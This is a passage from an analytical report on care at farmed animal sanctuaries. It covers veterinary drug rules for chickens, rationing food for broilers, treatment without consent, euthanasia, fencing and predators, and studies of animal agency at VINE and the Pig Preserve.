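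Vets who treat parrots can import deslorelin under a separate policy, but Logsdon explains that this policy does not cover chickens. She concludes, with regret, that there is currently no legal way to give a chicken a deslorelin implant in the United States. American sanctuaries have nevertheless used the implants since the early 2010s. Vets bear the legal risk, and some refuse to provide them.

Rules for food animals also forbid vets to give chickens some common bird medicines off-label, including the antibiotics enrofloxacin and metronidazole. One vet told Rosenfeld that she could use whatever she needed for pigeons and parrots, but might lose her licence if she did the same for chickens.

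These rules keep drug residues out of human food and slow the spread of antibiotic resistance. The residue argument hardly applies to a hen whom nobody will eat and whose eggs are fed back to the flock. But a regulator cannot easily distinguish her from a backyard hen whose owner sells eggs at the gate. *No Longer Livestock*, Faunalytics' summary of research on rescued large animals, describes a proposal for a register of rescued animals who have permanently left the food chain. A register would address the residue problem but not antibiotic resistance, which is a concern whoever eats the eggs.

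### How keepers learned to treat hens

Rosenfeld volunteered at sanctuaries and interviewed more than sixty keepers, volunteers and vets to find out how they learned to treat laying hens like Pandora, who was found outside a petrol station one winter. Veterinary schools offered them little guidance. Farm vets learn to protect the flock's output, so their usual advice for one sick hen is to cull her. Small-animal vets are more willing to treat an individual but know mainly dogs and cats. The best help often came from vets for birds and exotic pets, who see many egg-laying problems in parrots and turtles.

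Sue spent two or three years volunteering at a wildlife clinic and a centre for birds of prey to learn critical care. The staff there judged a bird by whether they could release it, and recommended euthanasia for conditions that Sue thought treatable. In the early 2000s, even bird specialists told her they did not treat chickens. She finally found a vet who treated them and knew about deslorelin, and other sanctuaries learned of the drug from her. Her sanctuary is the first known to have used it.

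Other keepers learned from their own records. Over two years, a Californian sanctuary sent most of its dead chickens for post-mortem examination, using a free state university service for detecting disease in the food supply. Most had died of reproductive problems. At a sanctuary in the Midwest, Rosenfeld helped draw up a checklist so that volunteers could examine birds every week and notice any who were losing weight. The shelter manager said that, until then, staff had noticed a chicken was ill only when it was too late to save her. A third sanctuary published calendars showing when it had given each hen an implant and when she began to lay again.

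Records like these can show what hens die of and roughly how long an implant lasts. They are much weaker evidence that a treatment works, because the keeper has no untreated group for comparison and usually changes several things at once. Most keepers would refuse to run the experiment needed to find out, so sanctuary medicine relies partly on experiments that its practitioners would not have allowed. The Open Sanctuary Project, for example, uses studies such as the German trial but labels them "non-compassionate" sources to make clear that it does not endorse the researchers' views about animals.

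Money also helped. One chicken sanctuary paid its vet full price to show that it wanted proper medicine for its birds, and he eventually put up a sign saying that he treats pet chickens. But Rosenfeld points out that poorer sanctuaries cannot afford this and have to provide much of the care themselves. Vets for farmed species are also scarce. Bast reports an estimate that in 2025 only 3.1% of US vets worked in food animal practice and another 5.6% in mixed practice.

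### Rationing food for meat birds

A broiler who eats as much as she wants soon becomes too heavy for her legs, and her heart may fail, so sanctuaries ration her food. With careful feeding, some broilers live for several years, though they seldom live as long as other chickens. Commercial turkeys need similar care, and so do pigs, who can weigh more than 300 kilos as adults. Weight makes existing damage worse. The Veterinarian's *Vet Ethics*, a column by the philosopher Simon Coghlan, mentions rescued pigs and chickens who need help with leg problems caused by genes and cramped housing.

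Rationing a broiler's food is harder to defend than giving a hen an implant that stops her laying, because the broiler is aware of what she is losing. The hen probably doesn't miss her eggs, but the broiler is hungry and wants to eat. Her hunger is no less real because breeders gave her that appetite.

Chicken companies face the same problem with the parents of meat birds, who must stay alive long enough to breed. They commonly feed growing parent birds between a quarter and a half of what the birds would eat freely, and the birds pace, drink too much and peck at objects that aren't food. Welfare scientists regard this as one of the industry's serious cruelties. A sanctuary keeper who rations a broiler's pellets does something similar for a better reason, but that reason doesn't reduce the bird's hunger.

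The better defence of rationing a broiler's food is that it lets her do other things she wants to do now. A bird light enough to walk can follow her companions, scratch for insects and get away from a bully, while one who has eaten freely may sit beside her food because she can't go anywhere else. A longer life is a fairly weak defence if she spends most of the extra time wanting food, and she presumably has no long-term plans that an early death would frustrate. So the right ration is the largest one that keeps her active, which a keeper can find only by weighing her and watching her walk. Setting it lower to add a few months would be hard to justify.

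Keepers can also make the same calories last longer by scattering feed in straw or offering leafy, watery food. This keeps a bird occupied and gives her more to eat. It may or may not make her less hungry, since studies of diluted feed for parent birds have had mixed results. For female broilers, The Open Sanctuary Project also suggests an implant to spare their fragile bodies the extra work of laying.

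### Shearing

Shearing is much simpler. Wild sheep shed their coats, but most wool breeds don't, and an uncut fleece keeps growing. The sheep may overheat, struggle to move, or attract flies that lay their eggs in soiled wool. In 2021 Edgar's Mission in Australia took in a stray called Baarack who was carrying about 35 kilos of fleece. Wool had grown over his eyes, and he could barely see.

The benefits of shearing are obvious within minutes, unlike the effects of an implant, and a sheep needs it only about once a year. It still involves holding down a frightened animal. The Open Sanctuary Project's example of unintentional harm is a shearer whose hand slips and cuts the skin. A sanctuary can reduce this risk by letting the shearer work slowly, whereas farms often pay by the sheep, which encourages speed. Selling the wool or using it in some other way doesn't affect whether the sheep needed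 shearing.

### Treatment without consent

Much of this care begins with catching an animal who does not want to be caught. The Open Sanctuary Project holds that residents should normally be able to walk away from anything they dislike, such as a scent diffuser or a person with a clipboard. It accepts that this isn't always possible during dental exams and medical treatment.

Animals can refuse by walking away, struggling or showing signs of stress, but the keeper has to work out what they are refusing. A hen who struggles while someone inserts an implant to stop her laying is objecting to the handling and the needle, but she cannot object to the end of laying because she does not know the implant will cause it. Keepers therefore tend to treat her struggle as a harm to weigh against the implant's benefit, and it rarely stops the procedure.

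Handling distresses some residents far more than others. The former fighting birds at Heartland were terrified of it because, the sanctuary's director told Rosenfeld, something bad had happened whenever people held them. But when Rosenfeld held the rooster Jaime and scratched his head, he gradually closed both eyes. When she stopped, he looked at her sideways until she started again. That response is fairly good evidence that he liked it. Stillness alone would have shown little, since frightened chickens often freeze. Abrell argues more generally that such interpretations are provisional and that a good keeper goes on revising them.

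Keepers can make treatment less frightening. A trained keeper can replace a hen's implant at the sanctuary, which spares her a journey to the vet. The Open Sanctuary Project considers full sedation an unnecessary risk for such a quick procedure and suggests numbing the skin instead. The Project also proposes testing whether a resident walks into a trailer more readily with a light on inside. Some animals can control even more of their own care, though this is harder for one hen in a flock of a hundred than for an animal with devoted staff. Abrell met a cockatoo called Maui who let her keepers know whom she wanted to look after her and when, according to a student's summary published by Vanderbilt University.

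An animal's refusal should count for more when the treatment is frequent and its benefit small. Suppose an old goat needs a painful injection twice a day for a condition that will kill her within months anyway. If she starts hiding when her keeper arrives, and stays hidden after the syringe is put away, the treatment may be spoiling the time it was meant to give her. Although she doesn't understand the medicine, she knows better than her keeper what her days are like.

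Keepers can give an animal's resistance to treatment too much weight or too little. Coghlan, summarising Donaldson and Kymlicka, warns that people's assumptions about animals' wellbeing may be false, untested or merely convenient. An overworked keeper may decide too readily that a difficult animal has "refused" her medicine, while a keeper who cannot face losing her may dismiss every protest as a failure to understand the treatment.

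### Deciding on euthanasia

Abrell, an anthropologist, did two years of fieldwork at American animal shelters and sanctuaries, including a farmed animal sanctuary in New York State. At a wildlife sanctuary in Hawaii, he found staff killing mice and chicks to feed birds of prey, and mongooses to protect waterfowl. The farmed animal sanctuary had no meat-eating residents, and staff there dealt with death mainly when a resident was sick or old. In Our Hen House's *Transcript for Episode 684, Interview with Elan Abrell*, he says that early sanctuaries had to work with veterinary schools to treat diseases of old age in farmed animals. When treatment fails, keepers ask whether an animal's quality of life is so poor that killing her would be kindest.

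Abrell uses the word "euthanasia" only for this situation, not for killing animals because a shelter is full. The distinction also excludes state-ordered killings to control disease, because the officials who order them don't consider whether death would be good for the particular bird.

The keeper, as owner, usually decides whether to euthanize an animal, and a vet advises and gives the injection. A vet can refuse to kill a healthy animal but generally cannot make a keeper euthanize a dying one. The arrangement works when they agree. Heartland's barn manager recalled that after the cockfighting rescue there, staff took "chicken after chicken after chicken" to be put down because the birds were so ill.

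Disagreements seem to be common at large-animal hospitals. Faunalytics summarises a survey of 130 vets, nurses, students and support staff at one academic hospital, apparently from Buck and Arbittier's *Care of rescued patients in large animal veterinary medicine* (2025). Buck is a counsellor based at the University of Pennsylvania's large-animal hospital, where Arbittier is a vet. Of the respondents, 87% named rescued or sanctuary patients as a source of ethical concern, and 55% found them more stressful to care for than other animals. The most common complaints were prolonging life despite suffering (90%) and withholding euthanasia (88%). But 51% had also been troubled by clients who withheld treatment from an animal with a good chance of recovery.

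These percentages count staff who had ever seen such cases, so they do not show how often sanctuaries wait too long. A specialist hospital also sees the most difficult patients, and nobody asked the keepers for their side. Still, a vet who worked with one of the sanctuaries in Rosenfeld's study also complained that it was reluctant to euthanise animals who were suffering and beyond help.

Keepers have reasons to distrust veterinary advice. Many have heard farm vets recommend killing an animal who later recovered or whom nobody had tried to treat. Logsdon asks chicken owners whether they want "a chicken, or this chicken", because the answer determines how much treatment makes sense. Vets trained on farms learned to treat animals for owners who want "a chicken". Keepers are biased too. They love the animal and have promised her a home for life, so agreeing to her death can feel like breaking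 that promise.

A scoring system might help them agree. Vets for dogs and cats often use one devised by the cancer specialist Alice Villalobos, which gives up to ten points each for pain, hunger, hydration, hygiene, happiness, mobility, and having more good days than bad. A total above 35 suggests the animal's quality of life is still acceptable. But the scale can mislead when applied to farmed animals. A broiler may eat eagerly while her heart is failing, so her appetite is a poor guide to her health, and sheep and chickens tend to hide pain. The hospital survey found no proper hospice guidelines for large animals.

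The biologist Marian Dawkins, quoted by The Open Sanctuary Project, offers a simpler test: is the animal healthy, and does she have what she wants? Old residents are often unhealthy, so the second question matters more. A keeper can record each day whether a resident still seeks out her friends, lies in the sun or comes for a favourite food, because people easily forget how much better she was a month ago.

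Rosenfeld avoids the phrase "quality of life" because disability scholars have found that people use it to undervalue disabled lives. The worry is reasonable, since a visitor, or a vet used to healthy herds, may pity a three-legged goat who is thoroughly enjoying herself. But keepers who drop the phrase still need to judge whether an animal is suffering too much to go on, and if they never do, they will leave some residents to die slowly.

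An animal's weight can limit how long keepers have to decide what to do. They can carry a lame hen to food and water for weeks while they see whether she improves. If a cow cannot stand, her weight begins to crush the muscles and nerves in her legs within hours, and after a day or so on the ground she may be unable to get up even if the original illness was treatable.

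## Fences, separation and acceptable danger

If a cow falls on a flat, open pasture, somebody will probably see her from the barn. On a wooded hill she may lie injured for hours, as Donaldson and Kymlicka point out. Clear sight lines are one reason so many sanctuaries have level fields with little but grass. Such fields make residents easier to protect, but an animal who spends her whole life in one may find it boring.

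### What each barrier is for

The outer fence protects residents from traffic, dogs, predators and neighbours with guns. It also protects the neighbours, since a loose cow can kill a driver or trample a garden. Shen, a landscape architecture student, lived at the Vermont sanctuary VINE for three weeks and reports in *Tending Sanctuary* (2022) that its electric fence generally keeps black bears away from the residents. In winter, another electric fence closes off the highest pasture solely to protect the cows from ice.

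Fences inside a sanctuary separate animals by species, sex or temperament. Keepers say that large animals may trample small ones, diseases may pass between species, one animal's feed may make another ill, and males may fight. Most of these fences protect other residents, so a bad-tempered ram kept alone loses company for the sake of the rest of the flock. Inner fences also make animals easier to count and catch, which is convenient for keepers, though residents benefit too if staff spend the time saved on care.

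Quarantine protects the animals already at the sanctuary from whatever a newcomer may be carrying. It is easy to defend because it normally ends after a few weeks. In 2022, however, because of avian flu, VINE was keeping a flock of chickens in their own yard instead of letting them mix with other species as usual. Cheryl, who coordinates animal care there, told Shen that researchers expected the deadly strain to stay. If a keeper confines hens for as long as wild birds carry the virus, the hens may spend the rest of their lives in quarantine.

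Some keepers also clear the enclosure of every plant that might poison a resident, such as red oak for horses or choke cherry for goats. The list for each species is so long that removing everything on it leaves almost bare ground. Donaldson and Kymlicka object that animals rarely eat toxic plants unless they are starving, and test unfamiliar ones in tiny amounts. This is reasonable for a goat who grew up browsing among older goats, but less reassuring for one who has never been outdoors. A few plants, such as yew, are also so toxic that several mouthfuls can kill a cow. Donaldson and Kymlicka accept that keepers should remove the worst plants, and suggest relying on plentiful food and experienced companions to protect residents from the rest.

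Predators are the main danger for birds. Keepers usually shut flocks in coops overnight, when foxes and raccoons hunt. By day, shrubs and low shelters give hens somewhere to run when a hawk appears, but the hawk may still reach them or wait. The Open Sanctuary Project's *An Introduction to Fostering Agency in Farmed Animals at Your Animal Sanctuary* therefore recommends netting over the yard, as well as evergreens and solid cover, because birds under a net may still feel exposed.

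Some residents help protect the others. VINE's dogs guard the birds against foxes, coyotes and raccoons, and its roosters raise the alarm when they see a hawk. Guinea fowl once chased off a fox who was about to take a duck, according to co-founder pattrice jones. At Farm Sanctuary, staff often see foxes and put out surplus eggs for them. Donaldson and Kymlicka report that foxes are not a significant problem there, and that flesh-eating rats are much harder to manage. It is unclear whether the eggs help, since free food might satisfy the foxes or attract more of them.

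### Separate fields or a shared yard

In the most common layout, the cows have one pasture, the sheep another and the pigs their own barn and field, while chickens, ducks and turkeys live in separate enclosures. Many animals do prefer their own kind, as keepers often say, but a keeper who has never let a sheep meet an alpaca cannot know whose company the sheep would choose. At VINE, a sheep called Shadow spends his time with the alpacas, and a pig called Valkyrie sleeps beside an alpaca. Farm Sanctuary's *A Q&A with Wendy Smith of Odd Man Inn* mentions a rooster, Bixby, who keeps company with a small group of disabled pigs.

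Instead of separating species, a sanctuary can let them mix in a space designed so that they can avoid one another. VINE does this in its Commons. Chickens there have shelters that larger animals cannot enter, and feeding stations keep the cows away from chicken feed, which would make the cows ill. A staff member lifts small chickens onto high places, out of reach of heavier birds, until they learn to get there themselves. Staff also forbid running in the barn and usually enforce the rule by calling out a reminder. During a delivery of unsold supermarket vegetables, Blattner and colleagues saw chickens and ducks walk about under excited cows, who were careful not to tread on them.

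The Commons still separates some animals. Two emus found the company stressful and got their own territory, and two rooster brothers sometimes have to live apart. Staff also have to introduce newcomers carefully, watch for disease and check that every animal is eating. One person can quickly check six sheep in a field, but in a mixed yard a timid goat may go hungry unnoticed because the other animals empty the trough. Working alone is a good reason for a keeper to separate species, but she might be able to mix them if she could afford help.

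Donaldson and Kymlicka say that mixed groups need plenty of space. Shen's figures suggest that this depends on the animals. VINE has about 115 acres, of which residents can use about 50:

| Area | Size | Main residents in 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Valley | 0.6 acres of garden | More than 300 chickens, some pigeons |
| Commons | 5.5 acres | More than 200 animals, mostly birds, with sheep, goats and a few cows |
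| Middle Pasture | 13 acres, about half forest | 9 cows |
| Back Pasture | 32 acres, half forest | 29 cows |

At VINE, the cows up the hill have more than an acre each and live almost entirely with other cows. In the Commons, about 40 animals share each acre. Most are birds, so this is less crowded than it sounds, but the density suggests that shelters, perches and supervision can matter as much as acreage. VINE also mixes species unusually freely, so its success doesn't show that an inexperienced keeper could safely do the same.

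### The gate between VINE's herds

The cows in the upper pastures wander in and out of the forest day and night. Staff bring them hay, check their health and count them, which can take hours because the cows have so much room. Jones thinks they would happily go further if the fence didn't stop them. The remaining 65 acres are a wildlife preserve, where wild animals take refuge in the hunting season. VINE could presumably let the cows into part of it, but the cows would graze the young forest and the daily count would take even longer.

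A gate separates the upper cows from the Commons. A few of them are too large or boisterous for a crowded yard, where they might run into smaller animals or mount a frail cow and injure her. Many others are allowed to live on either side. When Blattner and colleagues visited in 2018, a cow who wanted to change sides stood at the gate until somebody opened it. Some cows did this often and others never did.

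The gate removes much of what is objectionable about the fence for these cows, because they can try the other herd and come back if they dislike it. But a cow must wait for a person to notice her and guess correctly what she wants. Shen also saw cows at the gates around feeding time, and a hungry cow looks much like one who wants to move. The gate doesn't help the boisterous cows, whom staff keep out of the Commons for the sake of the animals there.

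Staff sometimes let a cow take a risk. They usually encourage frail cows to live in the Commons, where the ground is easier, but when one frail cow kept showing that she wanted to be with the upper herd, they let her join it. This decision is much easier to defend than letting a boisterous cow into a barn full of hens, because the danger fell mainly on the frail cow herself and staff could presumably have brought her back down if she had struggled.

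### The Pig Preserve

Fighting is a common reason for separating pigs, but the Pig Preserve in Tennessee tried to manage without separation. Its founder, Richard Hoyle, had kept miniature and farm pigs on 17 acres, which he came to think was far too little, according to Vegan Paradise's *The Pig Preserve*. In 2006 he began moving them to about 100 acres in Jamestown. By 2015 roughly 100 pigs of different breeds lived there among woods, pasture and ponds. They formed their own groups, foraged for some of their food and largely decided how much contact to have with people. Old and sick pigs lived in a smaller enclosure.

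Other sanctuaries sent Hoyle "problem" pigs, who were hard to handle or attacked their companions. The Preserve reported that much of their aggression disappeared rather quickly once they had more space and freedom. Donaldson and Kymlicka conclude that crowding and control had caused the trouble, and that keepers had wrongly blamed the pigs' characters.

This explanation is plausible, since a pig with room to retreat can end a quarrel by leaving. But the evidence is the keeper's own observation, and each pig got new companions, different food and woods to root in as well as more space. Sanctuaries probably sent pigs away when they were most aggressive, so some might have calmed down anyway. A keeper watching 100 pigs across 100 acres would also miss many fights.

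A proper test of whether more space reduces fighting would start with groups of pigs who already fight, and record bites, chases and wounds for several weeks. Researchers would then give randomly chosen groups more land and leave the others where they were, keeping companions, food and handling the same. The people counting wounds should not know which pigs had more land. A small sanctuary could run a simpler test by opening a gate to extra pasture in alternate months, with the order chosen at random. If the same pigs fought less whenever the gate was open, and this happened in several groups, space would be the likely cause. Adding bushes and barriers without adding land could help show whether pigs need more space or just somewhere to get out of sight.

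Hoyle no longer runs the site. Around 2021 another sanctuary, Odd Man Inn, took over 93 acres in Jamestown and about 160 pigs. News Talk 94.1's *Farm Animal Sanctuary Moving To Jamestown* identifies the place as the Pig Preserve. Odd Man Inn planned to bring its cows, sheep, goats and birds from Washington State, so the Preserve's experiment with keeping only pigs, in one large herd, seems to be over. Odd Man Inn built separate yards for its own pigs so that they could join the Tennessee herd gradually.

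The new keepers' account is much less flattering. In Farm Sanctuary's *We're All "Inn" This Together*, co-founder Wendy Smith says that the pigs had gone without medical care or basic health maintenance for many years and had no records. Visiting staff examined 70 of them, sent three to a university hospital and moved four to medical stalls. Yet Donaldson and Kymlicka wrote in 2015 that the Preserve monitored its pigs closely and gave them veterinary care. Care may have worsened after that. When HuffPost profiled Hoyle, he was nearing 70 and working from dawn to dusk every day of the year. By the handover, there were about 70% more pigs per acre than in 2015.

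Smith also says that bullying had been a problem, and that the bullied pigs' lives improved drastically once her team began managing the herd. Limping and tusk injuries also fell sharply. Her account seems to contradict Hoyle's, but it has much the same weaknesses. The team had just trimmed the hooves and tusks of every pig they examined, which should reduce limping and wounds even if the pigs fought as much as before. If the herd had become crowded by the time she arrived, bullying among the pigs doesn't show that Hoyle was wrong about space.

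The handover gives firmer evidence that pigs sometimes need to be confined for treatment. The property had nowhere suitable to hold pigs safely, so Odd Man Inn spent three months building fences and medical stalls before the clinic. Pigs who always have room to avoid people can also avoid the vet, so large enclosures need small pens within them that the pigs are used to entering.

### Shut in against their wishes

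At VINE, a rooster called Baldy goes to great lengths to stay out of the coop at night. Staff put him in anyway because he does not know how to avoid predators. He doesn't seem to know that he could be eaten, so his resistance isn't a decision to accept that risk. Being shut in also deprives him of relatively little, because he would spend most of the night asleep, whereas a predator could kill him. Staff are probably right to bring him in, although it would be worth finding out whether he objects to the coop itself, the other birds in it or being handled. He might accept a perch in a secure outdoor pen.

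The case of the doves is harder. VINE's aviaries hold some pigeons and doves who cannot return to the wild, and sanctuary coordinator Cheryl Wylie says that they clearly chafe at their confinement. Unlike Baldy, who has the whole day outside, these birds never get out, and flying any distance is one of the main things a dove's body is built to do. A bird who cannot feed herself or escape a hawk would probably die soon after release, so keeping her in may still be the better choice. But she remains frustrated even though she is safe, and a keeper who accepts this ought to look for something better, such as a much longer aviary.

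VINE's Muscovy ducks can fly over the boundary and come and go as they please. Some chickens and other ducks also live partly wild and return when they want to. VINE accepts this although the birds face predators outside. The ducks differ from the doves mainly in being able to look after themselves well enough to come back.

Staff apply different standards to different animals. During Shen's visit, a cow called Faith slipped through the cables of the electric fence to eat ferns. She stayed close to her herd, but staff lured her back. A hen called Gaia regularly went under the fence to dig in the forest, and staff left her alone because she always came home. A fox is a far greater danger to a hen than to a cow, so the animals' own safety cannot fully explain the difference. A wandering cow can cause a road accident, and people are much more likely to notice her and call the authorities.

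Many birds who could leave don't go far. Shen tracked two roosters in the Valley, marking their positions every two minutes for about an hour on each of several mornings. Neither went more than fifty feet from his coop, although both could have gone further, so the fence was not what kept them close to home on those mornings. A keeper who saw only that they stayed inside the fence might greatly overestimate how much it restricted them.

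### How dangerous freedom is

The biologist Jonathan Balcombe, whom Donaldson and Kymlicka cite, has said that the best life is not the safest life. Few keepers would disagree, since a hen might be safest in a locked room. But to decide how much danger is acceptable, keepers need to know how much their animals face, and nobody seems to have published a rate of predation, injury or escape for farmed animal sanctuaries.

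Blattner and colleagues say that the only injuries they knew of at VINE came from accidents or rough play, apart from a former fighting rooster who lost an eye in a fight. This is encouraging, but they were there for only four days. VINE had 470 chickens in early 2022. If predators killed one a month, the yearly loss would be about 2.5%, and a four-day visit would have only about a one in eight chance of coinciding with a death. Staff would know about deaths at other times, but a visitor might not think to ask and staff might not keep count.

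Keepers could produce useful figures without running an experiment. Those who shut birds in at night can count them then. They could record how many birds were outside each day, how many went missing and what killed any they found dead. They would also need to record harm from confinement, such as wounds from fights in a crowded coop, sore feet and infections, because counting only the hens taken by foxes would favour smaller yards.

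### Why residents can seldom leave

The Open Sanctuary Project acknowledges that residents remain in captivity and that giving them full control over their lives is impossible. Some residents depend on people because of their bodies. A heavy broiler cannot outrun a fox or fly into a tree, and a sheep who never sheds her wool will eventually need shearing. A healthy cow can do much more for herself. VINE's upper herd forages in the woods and sleeps there in summer, but it still depends on people for hay in the Vermont winter.

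For cows like these, the greatest danger outside the sanctuary is often people. In 2019, Ebony, a pregnant cow who had escaped slaughter, was living in a forest in upstate New York with another adult cow. Someone who lived nearby shot the other cow. Ebony gave birth to her calf, Ivory, in the forest, and both eventually came to VINE. They have not tried to leave, but they might if they had somewhere safe to go. Residents who get out may also end up in a pound or medical quarantine, and cows who reach a road may die there.

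Blattner and colleagues argue that VINE's boundaries could be looser if people outside treated the animals as neighbours instead of trespassers. A cow could then graze on the next hillside and come home in the evening. She would still face coyotes, traffic and snow, and the farmer who owned the hillside might reasonably object to losing the grass. Still, if a few neighbours agreed not to shoot or impound residents, some of the animals could have a larger range without a change in the law.

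Hardy domesticated birds can sometimes leave a sanctuary on their own, as the turkeys at the sanctuary near Kingston did. Nobody knows what became of them. Donaldson and Kymlicka say the turkeys would certainly have been safer at the sanctuary but may have chosen a life they preferred.

Even an animal who could live in the wild may have nowhere safe to go. Charity, a formerly wild sow who leads the herd in Jamestown, could probably still feed herself in the woods. But Tennessee law lets landowners shoot feral pigs, so her keepers have reason to fence her in.

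## How residents' wishes are read and given weight

Charity's keepers cannot ask her whether she would risk being shot to live in the woods. They can watch what she does, but inside the fence she can choose only among what they provide. To learn how residents would like to live, keepers have to interpret their behaviour and give them enough options for that behaviour to be informative.

### Small choices and large ones

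One duck at VINE avoided the big pond but enjoyed swimming in a children's paddling pool, so staff let him use one. Donaldson and Kymlicka call this micro-agency, choice within a way of life that someone else has fixed. Macro-agency is choice between ways of life, such as whom to live among, whether to raise young, or whether to live near humans. The female turkeys near Kingston had macro-agency, since they had experienced both the sanctuary and the wild flock before they left for good.

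Many residents can get what they want only with somebody's help. Autumn, the elderly cow who adopted a calf at VINE, dislikes the bustle of the morning feed, so she waits until the other animals have left the barn before going in to eat. She invented this routine, but it works only because Cheryl Wylie, the sanctuary coordinator, noticed it and saves grain for her. This is dependent agency, which means acting on one's own wishes with the help of others who read and respond to them. Donaldson and Kymlicka take the idea from the disability movement, which rejects the assumption that people must be self-sufficient to be free. The weakness of dependent agency is that a helper can misread a wish, or see the one that suits him, without anybody noticing.

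VINE's co-founder Miriam Jones calls the small daily choices of sanctuary life "fake freedoms". Donaldson and Kymlicka reply that these freedoms are neither fake nor trivial, but agree with her that most sanctuaries do not let animals explore different ways of life. They are right about the word "fake", since a duck who can swim where he likes does have that freedom. But Jones has identified a real danger, which is that a keeper who offers a pig three kinds of bedding may feel she has respected the pig's wishes, even though she has decided where and with whom the pig lives and whether the pig will ever have piglets.

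The philosopher Alasdair Cochrane doubts that animals need macro-agency. Donaldson and Kymlicka report his view that animals cannot form and revise a conception of a good life, so humans may make the fundamental decisions for them as long as their basic interests are satisfied. They answer that this makes choosing a life sound too intellectual. Many people, too, work out how to live by trying things, without ever reflecting on principles.

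This disagreement matters less in practice than it might seem. Even if Cochrane is right that freedom matters to a cow only for the good things it brings her, her keeper may not know whether she would be happier in the woods or near the barn, and letting her try both is a good way to find out. The two views lead to different decisions only once the keeper is confident of the answer and has to decide whether to keep offering the choice.

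### Four days at VINE

Blattner and colleagues' 2020 study of VINE is the most detailed attempt to observe such choices. Eight researchers from philosophy, law, politics and animal geography stayed at the sanctuary for four days in late April 2018, when it had more than 600 animals of about 18 species. They used multispecies ethnography, in which researchers learn about a community that includes animals by taking part in it, as anthropologists do with human communities. They helped to build fences and feed the animals, took notes, photographs and videos, and talked to the people who worked there. They had guiding questions but no hypotheses to test.

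The researchers take their definition of agency from the political theorist Sharon Krause. An animal exercises agency when she affects the world in ways that reflect her own desires or will, and this depends partly on "uptake", meaning whether others respond to her. By this definition, a cow who stands at a closed gate has little agency if everyone ignores her. The researchers therefore studied the staff's actions as well as the animals'. They then pooled their notes and sorted them into four themes: space, routine, social roles and social norms.

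Observations of how residents use space are among the most convincing because they need little interpretation. Two chickens who had recovered in the infirmary refused to leave and now live there with three others. Some ducks took over a rooster coop. The geese didn't much like the big pond and bathed in a water trough instead. A small goat called Mirena got into the middle of the hay feeder, where the good hay was.

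Residents had changed some of the routines that keepers set. Staff used to pick birds up in the open for a daily health check, but the birds' reactions persuaded them to do it as each bird leaves the coop in the morning. A male cow called CoCo had needed many penicillin injections for pneumonia, and afterwards he let Wylie and pattrice jones approach only if their hands were open. This is unusually precise evidence of a wish, because CoCo evidently did not mind the two women and was checking for a needle.

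The researchers described residents acting as guardians, teachers, friends and parents. When the researchers approached a group of cows, a horned cow named Equinox kept looking up from his hay to watch them while the others ate. The same thing happened the next day. They concluded that he had taken on the role of watching strangers and that the others relied on him for this. He may just have been the most nervous cow in the herd. To tell the difference, someone would have to see whether another cow took over when Equinox was away.

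The evidence for teaching is stronger. During the visit, a group of hens arrived from a laboratory, where they had drunk from sipper bottles all their lives. They did not know how to drink from a basin or look for food, and they learned from the birds already there. Blattner and colleagues accept that the older birds may not have meant to teach them.

The last theme was social norms, the unwritten rules for how residents treat one another. The researchers identified three norms: tolerating other members of the community, being careful with smaller animals, and touching freely. They had expected cows with horns to use them to get more food, but never saw this. Toleration had limits, since the chickens would tear apart a frog who strayed into their space.

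In the most striking example of a changed norm, staff said that 90 new hens calmed a yard full of bullying roosters. Pattrice jones attributes this to the hens preferring less violent males, so that aggression no longer brought a rooster status. But the roosters may simply have been busy with the hens. Nobody seems to have counted fights before and after the hens arrived, and the researchers did not see the change themselves.

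Her explanation is still plausible. In a forum run by the citizenship research network GLOBALCIT, Donaldson and Kymlicka point out that macaque species range from highly despotic to fairly egalitarian. In an experiment published in 1993, young rhesus macaques, a quarrelsome species, lived for five months with gentler stump-tailed macaques. They became much more likely to make up after a fight, while rhesus macaques who stayed among their own kind did not. The comparison group makes this much stronger evidence than the story of the roosters.

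### How much the VINE study shows

The researchers visited for only four days in April, so they did not see winter, when snow shrinks the space that animals can use, and could not follow any resident through a change of mind. Shen lived at VINE for three weeks, and the political theorist Pablo Castelló did eight weeks of fieldwork, according to Weisberg in *Sanctuaries as Refusal* (2025). But Shen chose VINE after reading the 2020 study, so researchers keep studying the same unusual sanctuary.

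Blattner and colleagues had to rely on the keepers for anything that happened before or after the visit. The keepers know the animals best, but they also have the most reason to believe that the animals are content. Still, Wylie said that the doves chafe at their confinement, so the keepers were not merely promoting the sanctuary.

The researchers were also sympathetic to VINE. Two of them disclose having given it modest donations, and Donaldson had already praised it as a model in 2015. They expected to find social norms and did. They also developed their themes together, as is normal in ethnography, so the study doesn't show whether two people watching Equinox separately would both have called him a guardian.

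The animals the study describes are probably not typical of VINE's residents. It names about thirty of more than 600, and the rooster Baldy seems to be the only chicken among them, although VINE has hundreds. The notes include cows, sheep and turkeys who walked up to the visitors. The pig Valkyrie hid from the visitors or ignored them, and a shy hen would hardly have appeared in the notes.

The study also had no comparison site, so it cannot show that freedom made the residents peaceful. VINE keeps its most boisterous cows out of the Commons, which alone would make the Commons calmer. A fair comparison would need observers to record the same behaviour at VINE and at a more conventional sanctuary with similar animals.

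A single duck in a paddling pool is good evidence for the study's simplest claim, that some farmed animals will make choices nobody planned for if they get the chance. The study is much weaker on its larger question, whether farmed animals want to live with people, because most of VINE's residents had depended on humans all their lives and had nowhere else to go.

### Preferences shaped by having few options

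A hen who has spent two years in a cage may stay inside when she is moved to a barn with an open door. She may like the barn, be frightened of open sky, or not know that there is anything outside worth having. If she stays because of her years in the cage, she has an adaptive preference, meaning one shaped by having had few options. Such a preference may not show what she would want with more options. The philosopher Jon Elster compared adaptive preferences to those of Aesop's fox, who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour.

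Blattner and colleagues say we should assume many of VINE's residents have preferences of this kind. The fighting roosters, for example, arrived terrified of every other bird, and a keeper who took that fear as their settled wish would have kept them alone for life. VINE introduced them to other birds slowly, and many now live in a flock.

But a keeper can also use the idea to dismiss any wish she finds inconvenient. If a pig avoids visitors, the keeper may decide that the pig's past has damaged her and that she needs more visitors. Blattner and colleagues suspect that past confinement may explain why two of VINE's emus want to live apart, yet VINE lets them. This seems right, because people's tastes also come from their upbringing, and knowing where a wish came from does not show that granting it would be bad for the animal.

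A sensible compromise is to respect the hen's wish to stay inside for now, but make it easy for her to change her mind. The keeper can leave the barn door open for months, put food and shelter just outside it, and house the hen with calm birds who go out every day. If she starts going out, the cage probably caused her earlier preference. If she still stays in, the cage may still be the cause, but by then there is little reason to overrule her.

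### What preference tests add

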